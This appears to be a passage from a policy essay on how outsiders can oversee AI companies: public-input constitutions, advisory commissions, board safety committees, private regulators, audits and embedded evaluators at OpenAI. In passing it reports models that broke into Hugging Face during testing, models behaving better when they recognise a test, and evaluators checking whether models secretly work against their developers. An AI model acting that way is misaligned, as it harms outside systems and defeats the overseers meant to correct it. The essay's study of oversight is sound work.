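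The researchers then trained one small model on each constitution. The two models performed about equally well on language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias in tests. This is good evidence that public input doesn't have to make a model worse. But the model was only for research, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result. Anthropic later added one principle from the experiment, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3.

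Participants in these experiments were asked how a chatbot should behave, which matters to people who talk to one, but not whether the company should build a more dangerous model or who should sit on its board.

A commission that OpenAI convened in 2025 came closer to asking who should govern. Daniel Zingale, a former adviser to three California governors, led it, and its members included the labour organiser Dolores Huerta. AP News' *OpenAI's advisory board calls for continued and strengthened nonprofit oversight* (2025) reported that the commission toured Californian communities and collected comments online. Many people liked OpenAI's mission but felt uninformed about how the company carried it out. They wanted to know where the important choices were made and by whom. The commissioners met senior engineers but avoided Altman to stay independent.

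Their report, published that July, said that AI was "too consequential" for a corporation alone to govern and that the nonprofit should stay in control. It asked OpenAI to give the nonprofit substantial money at once, make it accessible to everyday people and have them govern it. It also called for a rule that a human must always lead the nonprofit, and Zingale told AP News that this recommendation was serious.

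None of this bound OpenAI. It had already announced in May that the nonprofit would keep control, so the commission endorsed that decision but did not cause it. The Foundation has since given more money away, as the commission wanted, but it has not put everyday people in charge. Critics can at least use the report, which OpenAI paid for, as a standard for judging the company.

### A safety committee required by law

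Other proposals would keep the public off the board and have experts check the company on the public's behalf. In *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, law professors Fan and Nguyen (2025) propose that states require every AI start-up's board to have a safety committee. They doubt that unusual governance structures work, and point to the researchers who left OpenAI in 2024, including both leaders of the team responsible for controlling AI smarter than people.

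The proposed safety committee is modeled on the audit committee, which checks a public company's accounts. It would have three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. They would consult specialists inside and outside the company, recommend safety rules to the full board, require periodic audits, and monitor whether managers followed the rules. Anthropic's current committee on safety and risk would not qualify, because it has only two members and neither is an AI safety expert.

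The committee could improve substantive representation by making it harder for a board to overlook a danger, but it would do little for authorisation. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body for investors, could keep a list of possible members on its website. They describe the aim as making safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so the committee would have weak grounds for objecting to a release that threatened outsiders but probably not the share price.

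The proposed committee would also be less powerful than OpenAI's existing safety committee, which can stop a release. The law of the state where a company is incorporated generally governs its internal rules. If only Delaware required the committee, an AI company could reincorporate in another state, as SpaceX did when it left Delaware for Texas in 2024.

### Private regulators and compulsory audits

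Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a market in regulators. The government would license and oversee several private bodies, each with its own way of checking that AI companies take enough care. A company could join one of them or stay out. If it joined one and met its standard, people could not sue the company for injuries that its customers caused by misusing its models.

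Ball thinks one government agency would adapt too slowly, while several competing bodies could try different methods. He would have these bodies examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, instead of setting rules for models above a certain size. His approach makes sense because the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 were still in testing.

Competition could also lead the bodies to lower their standards. If one asks for two months of testing and another for two weeks, a company in a hurry will prefer the second. Ball's plan includes safeguards against this, but they work only if the officials who license the bodies are willing to offend powerful companies. The plan also rewards developers for joining by protecting them from some lawsuits. A patient hurt when criminals used a certified model to attack her hospital might lose the right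 to sue its developer. In return, she would get a promise that experts had checked the company beforehand.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, takes a different view of liability in its comments on a leading AI developer's policy blueprint. It argues that liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection from lawsuits, would give a company's other obligations consequences. It also questions whether the assessors need to be private, since a government team might be faster and more independent with only about five leading developers to assess.

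A state could instead require every large developer to hire an auditor. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Audits range from a brief check of one system to continuous monitoring designed to catch a company that lies. A required audit would give the public information that the company could not withhold at will, and a regulator could act on that information if the law allowed.

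The auditor may be reluctant to annoy the company that pays it. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid Arthur Andersen more for consulting than for the audit. A law could reduce this risk by letting a public body choose the auditor and forbidding the auditor to sell the company anything else.

### Evaluators inside the company

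Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company for weeks or months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which came much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every system. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

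After that break-in, two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated OpenAI on site. They initially had two days but ended up with six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

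In September, Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as employees, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Ten days later, OpenAI published the subjects it wanted assessors to cover and the principles they should follow, including one that would give OpenAI time to fix problems before the assessors published (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations.

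| Assessor | What it will examine | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Cannot publish what staff say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal, and the monitoring study still needs an agreed scope |
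| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because the assessors were credible and nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them. But he thought the agreements fell far short of Altman's promise. The projects were short, the assessors could not read staff Slack messages, and OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. None of the four would check whether OpenAI followed its own safety rules, which he considered an embedded evaluator's main job. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

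Suppose an engineer wants to tell Apollo's team that her manager switched off a monitor for a weekend. If OpenAI has not approved her as a contact, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with her, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She may then decide to say nothing, whereas an ordinary employee might have seen her complaint on Slack. If she does talk, Apollo cannot publish her account unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo finds its own evidence, though Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it.

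She might also worry about her job. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers who worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Fair or not, the firings could discourage other staff from speaking. All three said the new terms would make it easy for OpenAI to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, said he had asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating small improvements in access when Altman had already promised them far more, and nobody had a good answer.

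Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. They can also ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also says it has to balance access against security and confidentiality. This concern is fair because a careless assessor could leak a model worth billions, and METR also studies Anthropic, a competitor.

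Although security is a good reason to make an assessor use OpenAI's computers, it is a poor reason to let OpenAI choose which engineers she may interview. OpenAI also linked the agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge, and Mowshowitz feared that the company was backing away from that pledge.

The best evidence about the access comes from Transluce, one of the assessors. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce had just signed the agreement and had little reason to belittle it, whereas the publisher of Mother Jones was suing OpenAI. OpenAI had therefore not kept Altman's promise on access by November, although the pilots may lead to something closer to it. Transluce hopes for broader access in early 2027.

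### From information to power

Transluce's terms show how even limited access could be useful. It takes no payment from OpenAI beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It will report which requests for access OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers will know roughly what it could not examine. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its work.

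OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, but the Foundation's safety committee will receive the full version. The committee's access may matter more than the public report, because it gives outside directors findings that the staff they supervise did not write. However, the public can't tell whether the committee acts on the findings unless it explains its decisions.

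Published findings can still put outside pressure on a company. A November report on how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led some people in the field to call for new regulation, according to NPR. Governments can also act without waiting for an evaluator. In the week that OpenAI announced its agreements, California sued it over what the state called a loss of control in 80 incidents, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Bonta can ask a court to make OpenAI change its conduct, while Apollo and Transluce can only publish their findings and rely on others to act on them.

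OpenAI could give the assessors more influence without letting them run the company. Its safety committee could refuse to approve a major release until it had read the assessors' latest findings and published a short answer to each, leaving out details that would help an attacker. The directors could still reject the advice. But if the model later caused the harm that an assessor had warned about, the public would know that the directors had seen the warning and why they had gone ahead.
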